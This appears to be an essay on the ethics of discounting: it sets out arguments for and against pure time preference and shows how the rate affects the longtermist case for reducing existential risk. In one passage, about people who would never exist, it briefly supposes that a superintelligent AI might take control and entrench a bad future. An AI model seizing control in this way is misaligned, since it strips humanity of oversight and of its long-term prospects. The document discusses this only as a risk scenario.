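# Zero pure time preference and the longtermist case for reducing existential risk

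## What pure time preference is and the case for setting it at zero

Discounting means giving future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. Governments do it whenever they compare policies whose effects arrive at different dates, such as a dam, a vaccination programme or a cut in carbon emissions. Many of their reasons have little to do with the date itself. Future people may be richer, for example, or a predicted benefit may never arrive. Someone with a pure time preference gives welfare less weight simply because it comes later, even after accounting for every other difference. The rate of pure time preference, which economists write as ρ or δ, is the yearly percentage by which that weight falls.

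The rate matters to longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists usually hold that ρ should be zero, and many of them also argue for reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If most of the people who will ever live are still to come, the value of reducing that risk depends heavily on whether their welfare counts in full.

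Even a small rate of pure time preference greatly reduces the weight of welfare in the distant future, because the discount compounds. At 1% a year, welfare a century away counts for a little over a third as much as welfare today, and welfare 500 years away counts for about 1/145 as much. Parfit (1984) pointed out in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, that at 5% a year, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years.

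### The Ramsey formula

Much official discounting starts from a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the social discount rate, the total yearly rate at which a public decision-maker reduces the value of future costs and benefits. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η (eta) measures how quickly the benefit of an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer. If η is 1, someone who consumes twice as much as you gains half as much welfare from an extra dollar; if η is 2, they gain a quarter as much. So when consumption grows by g per cent a year, the welfare that a dollar buys shrinks by roughly ηg per cent a year, and a planner who counts everyone's welfare equally will still discount future dollars. With ρ at zero, η at 1 and growth at 2%, the social discount rate is 2%.

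The philosopher Hilary Greaves keeps these pieces apart by starting one step further back. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, sets out the value function behind most of the economic literature:

V = ∫ Δ(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

Total value is the sum over all moments t of u × N × Δ, where u is the welfare a person gets from consuming c, N is the number of people alive, and Δ is a weight. Pure time preference changes only Δ, while growth changes u. A zero rate of pure time preference means that Δ equals 1 at every date.

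Discounting can also account for opportunity cost. A dollar invested today can become several dollars later, so a public project has to do better than the investment it displaces. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) explains that r in Ramsey's equation is also the risk-free return on capital, and that the two sides of the equation are equal along an optimal path of saving. Some agencies, including the US Environmental Protection Agency, therefore rely on market returns, while the British Treasury builds its rate up from ρ and ηg. In either case, the return on capital reflects how much money can grow and does not show that anyone's welfare matters less.

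The best-known dispute over these numbers followed Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government. Stern used a social discount rate of 1.4%, while the economist William Nordhaus used 4.5%. A million dollars of damage a century from now is worth about $250,000 today at Stern's rate and about $12,000 at Nordhaus's. The rates differed partly because Nordhaus set ρ at 1.5% and Stern set it at 0.1%. Stern included that 0.1% only to account for the chance of human extinction, as Mogensen (2019) recounts in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*.

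### Parfit's case for neutrality

Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible", and many moral philosophers have agreed, including John Rawls, who was not a utilitarian. Their basic argument is that a person's date of birth does not make her needs less pressing or make her less deserving, so it should not weaken her claim on us.

Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher whose work longtermists cite most on this question, gave the idea its fullest defence in Appendix F of *Reasons and Persons*. He had already set out the arguments in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981). He asks what each reason people give for discounting supports, and repeatedly finds a morally relevant fact that tends to go along with distance in time. He objects that anyone who discounts for time instead of for that fact misstates what they believe, and will go wrong when that fact doesn't vary with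 time. He applies this argument to the lower probability of remote effects, then turns to reasons that would apply even if we could predict the future perfectly.

Opportunity cost gives no reason to discount benefits that people consume as they receive them. Suppose a proposed airport would destroy a stretch of beautiful countryside. If nobody builds it, people will enjoy the view every year. A discount rate gives less weight to enjoyment in later years, but nobody can reinvest next year's enjoyment and collect the proceeds in 2050.

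Parfit's harder example concerns a policy that risks causing genetic deformities. If we intend to compensate each affected child with a fixed sum, a deformity twenty years off is cheaper to provide for, because we can set aside a smaller amount now and let it grow. That is a good reason to budget less. It is no reason to think the later deformity matters less, and the difference shows as soon as we suppose that no compensation will in fact be paid, perhaps because nobody could tell which children the policy had affected. The cheapness of compensating them is then irrelevant. A planner who had folded it into a discount rate might never notice, and would go on treating a deformity in twenty years as a fraction of one next year. (Parfit puts the fraction at a tenth. At 10% a year it is nearer a sixth, which does not affect his point.)

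Parfit accepts that if our successors are better off than we are, an extra dollar will do them less good, and a benefit to them may count for less in justice. Both are reasons to discount for wealth, and they don't apply to any successors who may be poorer than we are. The Ramsey formula already accounts for rising wealth in the term ηg, so a planner who also raised ρ for these reasons would count them twice.

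Many economists worry most that a zero rate would demand excessive sacrifice. Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment open only to the first generation that pays a small return for ever. If ρ is zero, almost any sacrifice by that generation seems worth making, because endless generations would benefit. Arrow calculated that it might have to save at least two-thirds of its income, which he found unacceptable. Parfit replies that people who share Arrow's reaction believe in a limit on what morality can demand of one generation, and should say so rather than discount the future. He asks us to imagine that we could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one later. Discounting could lead us to prevent the minor one, even though both options require the same sacrifice from us.

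Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, reply that we will hardly ever face that choice. Far more often, only we can stop the nearer catastrophe, while later people will have a chance to stop the later one. This is a fair point about policy, but it depends on who can help, whereas a fixed yearly discount would favour the nearer catastrophe even if later people could do nothing about the later one.

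Parfit compares distance in time with distance in space. Distance in space also goes along with facts that matter, since our families tend to live in the same building as us and our fellow citizens live nearer than most foreigners. But nobody concludes that we should care less about the effects of our acts "at a rate of n percent per yard".

Parfit's most quoted example, the broken glass, comes from the main text of the book. He supposes that he leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood and that a hundred years later it wounds a child, who would have been unharmed if he had buried it safely. He uses the case to reject the view that we owe nothing to people who cannot benefit or harm us in return. A few paragraphs later, he attacks discounting itself with a different example, in which he shoots an arrow into a wood and wounds someone he cannot see. He argues that his distance from the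 victim does not excuse him.

These cases make it very hard to believe that a victim in the distant future counts for nothing, but they are weaker evidence against a mild discount. Someone who discounts at 1% a year would still give the child in the wood more than a third of the weight of a child today, and could agree that leaving the glass was wrong. Testing whether victims at different dates deserve equal weight requires a choice between them, and Parfit's later critics have focused on such choices.

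### Worth less, or owed less?

The claim that future welfare counts for less can be about value or about duty. As a claim about value, it means that a later life is less good, or a later hour of pain less bad, than the same thing now. As a claim about duty, it means that we owe more to people who are near us in time, although their welfare is worth no more than anyone else's. Similarly, a parent who saves her own child before a stranger's does not think the stranger's child is worth less. Greaves makes the corresponding distinction between the theory of the good, which ranks outcomes, and the theory of the right, which concerns what an agent should do, and notes that economists' value functions most naturally belong to the theory of the good.

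Nearly all recent defenders of a positive rate present it as a claim about duty rather than about value. Beard and Kaczmarek even call it "absurd" to think that present welfare is better in itself.

Mogensen bases a case for discounting on kinship. The next generation will be our children, nephews and nieces, and the one after that our grandchildren, and ordinary morality lets us favour closer relatives more. He calls this discounting for kinship. It is not strictly pure time preference, because it depends on distance in the family tree and uses the date only as a stand-in. The idea appealed to Stern, who described it as the only ethical argument for a positive rate that had any traction.

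Parfit had considered a discount based on kinship and raised two difficulties. First, he thought special ties make no difference when we are inflicting severe harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people would turn a runaway trolley away from five strangers and onto one, but would think it far worse, perhaps forbidden, if the one were their own child. Second, Parfit held that kinship could not support a constant yearly rate, since the discount would have to fade out. Mogensen agrees, but takes this as a reason to give the discount a different shape, not as an objection to it.

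He is more open than most about the limits of his view. Kinship gives me a reason to put my grandchildren ahead of their descendants, but not to put a stranger in Bangladesh today ahead of one living there in 2150, because I am related to neither. That would return rich countries to a rate of zero for much climate policy.

Mogensen responds by considering the reasons people have as a group rather than individually. Suppose two parents each have a child drowning, and a third drowning child is a stranger to both. Neither parent can save anyone alone, but together they can save two children. As a pair, they have most reason to save their own two, even though neither parent has any reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger. In the same way, he argues, living humanity as a whole has stronger reasons to care about the next generation than about remote ones, and from that standpoint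 no future person is a stranger. He leaves open who belongs to this "world community" and whether it can have reasons at all. Even if it can, the argument applies much better to a global climate treaty than to a single donor or government.

### Lloyd's bunker

In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Harry Lloyd (2021) argues for discounting based on time itself rather than a proxy for it. On his view, which he calls Robust Temporalism, closeness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives, and sometimes requires us to save the smaller number of people.

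In Lloyd's main case, Bunker, a woman will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker with two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days. The other will destroy a different town in seventy years, when that town will have 6,000 people. She can disarm only one. Lloyd reports that many people he has talked to think she should save the 5,000. He adds that we can suppose the two towns are very much alike, so the later one is no harder to picture, which makes it difficult to attribute the reaction to a failure of imagination.

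Very little discounting is enough to produce this answer. At a constant rate of about 0.26% a year, 6,000 lives in seventy years count the same as 5,000 now. The evidence is also informal, since it comes from a report of conversations. So Bunker suggests that some people lean towards the present when the numbers are close, but leaves open how far they would go.

Lloyd then tries to explain why time should matter. At any moment, a person can affect only a certain region of space and time, because nothing travels backwards in time or faster than light. He calls this her region of moral concern, because she can have duties only about events inside it. The woman's region is almost the same as that of the 5,000 five days from now. By the time the second missile is due, seventy years of events will be in the past, where the 6,000 cannot affect them. The woman and the first town are therefore jointly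 responsible for a stretch of history, and Lloyd suggests that this shared responsibility creates a special obligation, somewhat as friendship or nationality does.

One real advantage of the proposal is that Lloyd can answer Parfit's remark about yards. If two people need saving at the same moment in different places, their regions overlap with the rescuer's to the same degree, so the argument does not discount the duty to save for distance in space.

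It also has the odd result that time cannot weaken what we owe a being that is not a moral agent, because such a being has no duties and hence no region of moral concern. Lloyd accepts this. If the child in Parfit's wood is too young to be a moral agent, her injury is not discounted at all, while her mother's would be. Lloyd also admits that he cannot yet define "degree of overlap", since the future may have no end. This gap matters because seventy years is a tiny fraction of a future lasting millions of years, and it is unclear why losing that fraction should weaken a duty by a sixth, as Bunker requires.

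Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that a shared burden of this kind creates any obligation. People alive today could have owned slaves and would then have owed them reparations, a duty that later generations could not share. It seems absurd that this merely possible guilt should bind us more closely to one another.

Their argument starts from the fact that causation runs one way, so people alive now can help both the present and the future, but people in the future can never help us. They picture miners trapped in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that one can crawl through only from A to B. You are in shaft A and can rescue one person in either shaft. Miners in B could be rescued by people from both shafts, but miners in A only by people in A. If everyone gave both groups equal attention, those in B would receive more care in total. They argue that you should therefore favour A, and that the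 living should favour the living for the same reason. They add that it would be unfair to load the work of improving the future onto early generations just because early investments grow.

This is a serious argument about how to share out work, but it doesn't fit well with discounting by a percentage each year. The reason to favour shaft A is that the miners in B have other help. If we knew that nobody in B would help, that reason would seem to disappear. Beard and Kaczmarek raise almost the same case in a footnote, where future people could help one another but will not, and leave it for later work. Parfit's complaint also applies here, because if what matters is whether others can and will help, we should ask that directly.

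### Why the discount has to level off

Parfit and Lloyd disagree about nearly everything on this subject, but they agree on the shape of an acceptable discount. Parfit allows that effects on our children might concern us more than effects on our grandchildren, then asks whether effects on the fifth generation should concern us more than effects on the sixth. Kinship adds to the concern we owe anybody. That extra concern fades over the generations, but the basic concern remains, so a discount should not leave our remote descendants with less concern than we owe strangers.

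Lloyd reaches the same conclusion through arithmetic. Under any constant positive rate, the weight of a life approaches zero the further in the future it is, so one life today eventually outweighs a billion later ones. At 1% a year, that happens after about 2,100 years. Lloyd thinks no distance in time could justify such a trade, because besides the special duties that closeness creates, we have a general duty to save people that does not fade. On this view, the weight of a life must settle at some level above zero.

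A discount of this shape leads to what economists call time inconsistency, which only a constant rate avoids. Suppose a life in danger now has a weight of 1, a life fifty years off a half, and any life two centuries off or more a fifth. A planner must choose between saving 100 people in 200 years and 150 people in 250 years. Today both groups get a weight of a fifth, so she should choose the 150. Two centuries later, the 100 are in immediate danger and get full weight, while the 150 are fifty years away and count as 75, so her successor should choose the 100.

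Lloyd and Mogensen both think it is acceptable for our present preferences to conflict with those that we or our successors will have later. Lloyd imagines a man who endows a museum for his wife, an archaeologist, and then learns from an oracle that he will one day be widowed and marry a cancer researcher. The man now has a reason to prevent his later self from redirecting the money, even though his later self will have good reasons for wanting to. Mogensen observes that a society two centuries from now will consist of different people with different loyalties, and that two people can disagree without either being inconsistent.

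Mogensen and Lloyd disagree about where the floor lies. Mogensen compares future people to strangers alive today. Applying the discount that a 1.5% rate produces over 500 years to those strangers would mean counting one of our own above 1,710 of them, which he considers excessive clan loyalty. He thinks the weight should never drop below about 1/500, which it would do after little more than four centuries at a constant 1.5%. Lloyd finds it plausible that the floor is lower. Neither offers more than a considered hunch about the floor, although it matters more than the yearly rate for anyone weighing the claims of very large future populations.

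### What people believe about the rate

Some writers defend discounting on the grounds that most voters do it. Parfit replied that this is relevant to whether a democratic government may override its citizens, but not to whether the citizens are right. Citizens' views are also less clear than one might expect.

Both sides cite a survey that Shane Frederick published in 2003. When he asked people to compare a death from pollution next year with one in a hundred years, 64% called them equally bad. When asked to choose between saving 300 lives in this generation and saving 100 in each of three generations, 80% chose the second option. Critics of discounting take these results as support. Lloyd objects that "equally bad" is a judgement about value, which he doesn't need to dispute, and that the second question mixes timing with equality between generations.

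He points to different answers in the same survey. Frederick also asked how many lives a programme would have to save in a hundred years to match saving 100 this year. The median reply was 324, a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. When offered a choice, 54% preferred saving 100 people now and 50 in twenty-five years to saving 55 now and 105 in twenty-five years, though the second option saves ten more lives. Frederick warned that posing such a choice may suggest to respondents that future lives should count for less, and that they may doubt whether the promised rescues would happen. The same people seem able to believe both that two deaths are equally bad and that they have a stronger reason to prevent the nearer one.

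Specialists are divided too. Drupp and colleagues surveyed over 200 academics who had published on social discounting. Zero was the most common recommendation for ρ, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. Drupp and colleagues could not confirm a statement by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that there was "a broad consensus" for a rate at or near zero.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, later put the same questions to philosophers and compared their answers with the economists'. Zero was again the most common answer in both groups, given by 64% of the philosophers who gave a figure and 25% of the economists. The philosophers' median was zero, though a few high answers pulled their mean up to 0.9%. Only 29 philosophers replied and only 15 of them gave any numbers, so the 64% represents at most nine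 people. The two professions hardly differed on the overall social discount rate. All but one of the philosophers who answered would accept 2%, a rate that someone who sets ρ at zero can reach through economic growth alone.

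## From a zero rate to the priority of existential risk

Two planners who both use a 2% social discount rate can still place very different values on preventing human extinction. Economic growth is a reason to discount future dollars, but extinction would take away lives, so those values depend mainly on ρ, the rate of pure time preference.

A zero rate is still only one premise of the longtermist argument, which in full runs roughly as follows:

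1. Welfare counts equally whenever it occurs.
2. The expected number of future lives is enormous.
3. It would be a great loss if those lives never happened, or went much worse than they could have.
4. We can change the probability of that loss.
5. We should rank our options by expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

### Parfit's two wars and Bostrom's delay

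Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believes the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thinks most people would say the opposite. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, the Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the second war would destroy nearly all of civilisation's possible history.

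Parfit put no numbers on the recovery, but an example shows how discounting would affect his answer. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, the whole future of a steady population, however long, counts for no more than 100 undiscounted years. If the survivors of the first war multiplied by 2% a year, they would need about 230 years to restore their numbers. For a planner who discounts at 1%, the losses over that period would amount to about four-fifths of the future's value, so she would side with most people against Parfit. At 0.1%, the first war would destroy only about a sixth of that value, and she would agree with him.

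Many longtermists use the total view to explain why extinction would be such a great loss. On this view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare, including the welfare of additional people. Parfit thought that people who reject the total view could still agree that extinction would be such a loss, because it would also end the sciences, the arts and moral progress when they may have barely begun. This broadens the argument's appeal but makes it harder to quantify, because someone who wants humanity to finish its scientific work need not think that a future twice as long is twice as valuable.

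In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that if our descendants could settle the local supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay would forgo at least a hundred trillion potential lives. He still advised utilitarians to put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology. In a future lasting a billion years, a ten-million-year delay loses only 1% of the potential lives, while extinction loses all of them, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about ten million years.

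### Putting a price on it

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the fullest version of the argument in *The case for strong longtermism*. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now, are the most important feature of our most important decisions. To test this, they ask whether the best spending on the far future does many times more good than the best spending on the present. They use insecticide-treated bednets against malaria as their example of the best present spending. These save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

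"The Case for Strong Longtermism" gives three estimates of the expected number of future lives. The main one, 10²⁴, gives some weight to space settlement and to conscious digital minds. The low estimate, 10¹⁸, gives these possibilities far less weight. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species might, with ten billion lives a century. Critics doubt that even this many future lives are likely, but the number is far smaller than Bostrom's estimate, which assumes that humanity settles other galaxies.

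A large future matters to our decisions only if we can affect it predictably. The expected effects of most of what we do probably shrink as time passes, but some last. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley 2021) illustrates this with a golf ball that the wind blows around a green until it drops into a hole, where it stays. Extinction is like the hole, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. A small change in the chance of extinction therefore has expected effects that last as long as humanity would otherwise have survived.

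Greaves and MacAskill then estimate how many lives, or the equivalent in value, $100 would save on each estimate of the future:

| Spending | Main (10²⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Restricted (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the restricted estimate, AI safety is the only one of these that beats bednets, and it has the weakest evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 1–10% they report as typical of expert judgement. They also suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove one-hundredth of that risk, a reduction of one in 100,000. They say the neglect of AI safety is crucial to their argument. In 2021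 the only major foundation focused on it was spending under $30 million a year, so the return on another $100 today may be quite different.

Estimates of the cost-effectiveness of asteroid defence vary widely, even though the science is good. Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk this century. With 10¹⁴ future lives, that saves a life for every $400, or 0.25 lives per $100. This is about 9,000 times the figure in the table for the same expected number of future people, mostly because the table assumes a far smaller initial risk of extinction. At zero ρ, the main estimate is so large that an uncertainty of this size matters little, but on the restricted estimate, asteroid defence could be ten times better than bednets or hundreds of times worse, depending on which figure is used.

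### People who would never exist

Someone who accepts a zero rate can still see little loss in a future without people. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but the generations that would have followed would never exist, so nobody in them would be worse off. Their welfare therefore gets no weight at any date, whatever the value of ρ.

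In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues against the view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Suppose a couple could conceive now and have a child who will suffer from migraines, or wait a few months and have a different child who won't. Surely it is better to have the child without migraines. But the view implies that the two choices are equally good, because having either child is exactly as good as having none.

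Someone with person-affecting sympathies can reply that outcomes containing different people are impossible to compare, rather than equally good. Greaves and MacAskill find this implausible. It would also leave very few policies that we could compare, because almost any large policy changes who meets whom, and so who is born.

Their main reply, which doesn't depend on winning this dispute, is that some catastrophes would make future lives worse without reducing their number. A dictator who controlled the first superintelligent AI might use it to entrench an ideology for as long as civilisation lasts, or the AI itself might take control. In either case, they argue, there could still be a vast population, and on most views about future people, it is better for those people to live well than badly.

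This saves a form of longtermism, but it changes what a longtermist with person-affecting views should work on. She has a reason to influence who or what controls advanced AI, but her only reason to deflect an asteroid is the interests of the people it would kill. The size of the loss is also harder to judge, because Greaves and MacAskill allow that the population in these scenarios might consist almost entirely of AI systems. In that case, how bad the outcome would be depends on whether those systems have welfare and how their lives go.

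### How much depends on the rate being exactly zero

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill claims only that future people matter significantly, not that they matter as much as present people. He grants that we may favour our family and friends, and that we may owe something extra to people who have benefited us, which future people cannot do. But he argues that neither concession allows us to ignore future people. He imagines that we discover Atlantis, a civilisation on the sea floor whose citizens our waste is poisoning. We would have no special ties to the Atlanteans and no favours to repay, but he thinks we should still seriously consider how our actions affect them.

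Whether that is enough depends on the form the discount takes. Greaves and MacAskill call a zero rate of pure time preference "near-essential" to their argument and say that even a modest positive rate would defeat it. In *Astronomical Waste*, by contrast, Bostrom wrote that his conclusion could accommodate some discounting. Neither worked through an example, but their own inputs make it possible to do so:

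| Pure time preference | Delay worth one percentage point less risk | Lives saved per $100 of AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million years | 100 |
| 0.1% a year | 10 years | 0.1 |
| 1% a year | 1 year | 0.01 |
| 1% a year, levelling off at 1% of full weight | about 10 million years | about 1 |

The delays assume Bostrom's billion-year future and a high chance of surviving to enjoy it. At a constant rate ρ, a delay of D years reduces the value of everything that follows by a fraction of about ρ × D, so a planner should accept a delay of no more than about 0.01/ρ years to reduce risk by one percentage point. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the future. At a rate of 0.1%, it is about ten years whether the future lasts a billion years or a trillion.

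For AI safety, the calculation spreads the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives evenly over a million years and treats the catastrophe as immediate. That puts 10⁸ lives at stake each year, and $100 cuts the risk by 10⁻¹². Bednets, which save 0.025 lives per $100, overtake AI safety once ρ passes 0.4% a year. The median rate among the economists whom Drupp and colleagues surveyed is slightly higher, at 0.5%. Even at 0.1%, AI safety's lead falls from 4,000-fold to fourfold, which means little when the inputs are this uncertain. On these numbers, "near-essential" is a fair description.

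Larger populations can make up for discounting, provided they arrive soon. If the main estimate's 10²⁴ lives came at a steady 10¹⁴ a year, AI safety would still beat bednets at a 1% discount rate as long as that population appeared within about 1,300 years, but not if it took much longer. This helps to explain Bostrom's remark, which he made before turning to existential risk, about the claim that settling space slowly wastes an enormous amount of value. With a hundred trillion lives a second at stake, that claim can hold under some discounting. His ten-million-year trade-off fails at any ordinary constant rate, however many people live in the future.

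A discount that levels off weakens the longtermist case far less. If every life in the distant future keeps 1% of its full weight, those lives still account for nearly all the value. Bostrom's trade-off hardly changes, because the delay and the catastrophe both become about a hundredth as important. The AI example still saves the equivalent of about one life per $100, forty times as many as bednets. With the floor of about 1/500 that Mogensen proposes, it saves about 0.2 lives per $100, eight times as many as bednets. Bednets would save more only if the floor were below 1/4,000.

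So the longtermist needs distant people to keep only some minimum weight, which is much less than exact equality with present people. This is easier to defend, since Parfit, Mogensen and Lloyd all accept such a minimum, and it fits the modest claim in MacAskill's book. Greaves and colleagues defend a zero rate with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people in a hundred years. The example doesn't by itself show that the rate should be zero, because anyone who discounts at less than about 0.77% a year would also save the two.

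### When the rate cancels out

ρ makes no difference to one kind of decision about extinction. The economist Charles Jones found this result in a model that weighs the economic gains from advanced AI against the chance that it kills everyone. *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that the result holds much more generally.

Let V be the value of the whole future, with each moment's welfare multiplied by the number of people alive and by whatever discount one likes. Suppose that a technology would multiply everyone's welfare by k from now on, at every date, but that humanity has only a probability s of surviving its development. If we survive, the future is worth kV, since a constant multiplier applies equally to every moment. If we don't, it is worth nothing. The gamble is therefore worth skV, and it beats the status quo when

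skV > V, that is, when s > 1/k.

V cancels, and the discount rate cancels with it. The size of the population and any later risk of extinction also cancel, as long as the technology doesn't change them. A planner who discounts at 5% should therefore take exactly the same gambles as one who doesn't discount at all.

By this reasoning, a technology that would make life ten times better would be worth a 90% chance of extinction. Ord admits that this is "a little disconcerting", but points out that calling a life twice as good arguably just means that it would be worth accepting a 50% chance of death to get it. He adds that a large risk can be worth taking only when there is no safer way to get the same benefit, and most people who worry about AI risk want developers to go slowly and carefully, not to give up the technology permanently.

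The discount rate, ρ, matters again for that choice, because a delay moves the benefits to later dates, where a discounter gives them less weight. The choice between AI safety and bednets also depends on ρ, because bednets do their good now, while a lower risk of extinction brings benefits over the whole future. Ord's result covers only cases where the gain and the possible loss are both permanent and begin at the same time, which excludes most of the choices that longtermists discuss.

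### If only people alive today count

More than two decades after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2026) returned to the question of delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this time counting only the interests of people who already exist. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would develop medicine good enough to extend this to 1,400 years. On those figures, launching superintelligence at once raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If safety research reduces the risk over time, he finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow.

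A positive discount rate would have made long delays harder to justify in the 2003 trade-off, but in the 2026 model it usually makes the best delay longer. This is because discounting reduces the weight of the centuries of extra life much more than the weight of the danger of dying soon. It favours an earlier launch only if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer, since an impatient person then wants the improvement sooner. Bostrom left the analysis that includes future generations for later work, so his tolerance of high risk doesn't replace the earlier argument for caution, though it shows how much of that argument came from counting people who do not yet exist.

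Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the interests of living people can also justify far more spending on preventing catastrophe. They apply the cost-benefit methods American agencies already use to a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they project would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

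Shulman and Thornley then discount this at 7% a year, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of it goes to Americans alive today. The package passes the test at a rate far higher than any plausible ρ, with no weight on foreigners or future generations. The figure of 0.1 percentage points is the weak point, because it rests on their judgement of what is plausible, not on evidence from past programmes. But the package would break even for living Americans at a little under 0.08 points, and Shulman and Thornley's best guess is 0.5.

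Shulman and Thornley see it as an advantage that their cost-benefit argument justifies less than the longtermist one. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for even a tiny reduction in existential risk, and they think no democracy could keep up such a policy. They expect a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much. The two policies differ mainly on measures that do little for people alive now, such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. They suggest that longtermists persuade their fellow citizens to care more about the distant future, and that governments then fund as much of this work as those citizens are willing to pay for.

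## Discounting for the chance of catastrophe instead of for time

Someone who sets ρ at zero can still have a reason to give the far future less weight, because there may be no one alive then. If humanity dies out in 2900, money spent to benefit people in the year 3000 does them no good. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it is less clear whether the risk of extinction justifies a discount rate and how much it weakens the longtermist argument.

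Parfit thought that people who discount for uncertainty confuse how likely a prediction is to be correct with how much the predicted event matters. In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, he agrees that predictions about the further future are often less likely to be correct, but argues that if a prediction is correct, the event's date gives us no reason to count it for less. He thinks we should discount for the event's probability, which doesn't fall by a fixed percentage each year and sometimes rises. For example, if we bury nuclear waste in containers that slowly corrode, they are more likely to have leaked after 10,000 years than after ten, so a planner who used a yearly discount for uncertainty would adjust in the wrong direction.

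Mintz-Woo (2019) replies in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* that a yearly discount rate can be a legitimate shortcut for certain events. The event's probability must not depend on anything in the planner's model, and her choice of policy must make no difference once the event has happened. Extinction usually qualifies when we compare climate policies. If an unrelated disaster kills everyone in 2150, our emissions in 2030 make no difference after that. A plague that kills only some people doesn't qualify, because the number of victims depends on the size of the population, which earlier policies affect.

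For events that do qualify, Mintz-Woo shows that discounting ranks policies in the same order as a full expected value calculation. But his conditions exclude policies meant to prevent extinction, because the probability of extinction then depends on which policy we choose. To judge those policies, a planner has to take the risk out of the discount rate and consider it directly, as Parfit recommended.

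### Ord's catastrophe rate

Ord does this in an appendix to *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. He examines which terms of the Ramsey formula apply to the loss of humanity's future. The growth term, ηg, doesn't apply, because it discounts extra money for people who are already rich, whereas humanity's survival determines whether there will be any people at all.

Ord sets pure time preference at zero for the usual reason. This leaves the catastrophe rate, the yearly probability that humanity suffers a catastrophe that ends its future. He keeps it because we should give less weight to benefits that may never arrive. With ρ at zero, the expected value of the future is

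V = ∫ S(t) · N(t) · u(t) dt

This is Greaves's value function with S(t), the probability that humanity survives until time t, in place of the weight Δ.

Stern's 0.1% a year is the best-known catastrophe rate. It gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century, which many people would find believable. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same rate to longer periods. The chance of surviving 5,000 years is only 0.7%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is less than 1 in 22,000. On average, humanity would last about another 1,000 years.

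An annual catastrophe rate of 0.1% that we can't change weakens the longtermist argument as much as a ρ of 0.1%, which makes AI safety only four times as good as bednets on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. The million-year future in that estimate corresponds to an annual catastrophe rate of roughly one in a million.

Unlike the rate of pure time preference, the catastrophe rate is something we may be able to lower by reducing risks such as asteroids and pandemics. Suppose we could permanently cut it from 0.02% to 0.01% a year. With ρ at zero, the value of a steady future would rise from 5,000 years to 10,000. With ρ at 0.1%, it would rise only from about 830 years to 910. When ρ is zero, a cut of a given size also adds more value if the catastrophe rate is already low. Lowering the rate by the same amount from 0.1% to 0.09% would add only about 110 years.

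### Why high risk can make prevention less valuable

Longtermists often support their case with high estimates of existential risk, such as Ord's one in six for the century to 2100. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high risk may instead weaken that case. He starts from a simple model that Ord had used, in which every century has the same value, v, if humanity survives it, and the same probability of extinction, q.

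Let V be the value of the whole future. We get none of it unless we survive this century, which has a probability of 1 − q. If we do, we gain v and then face a future exactly like the one we face now, worth V again. So

V = (1 − q)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − q)/q.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

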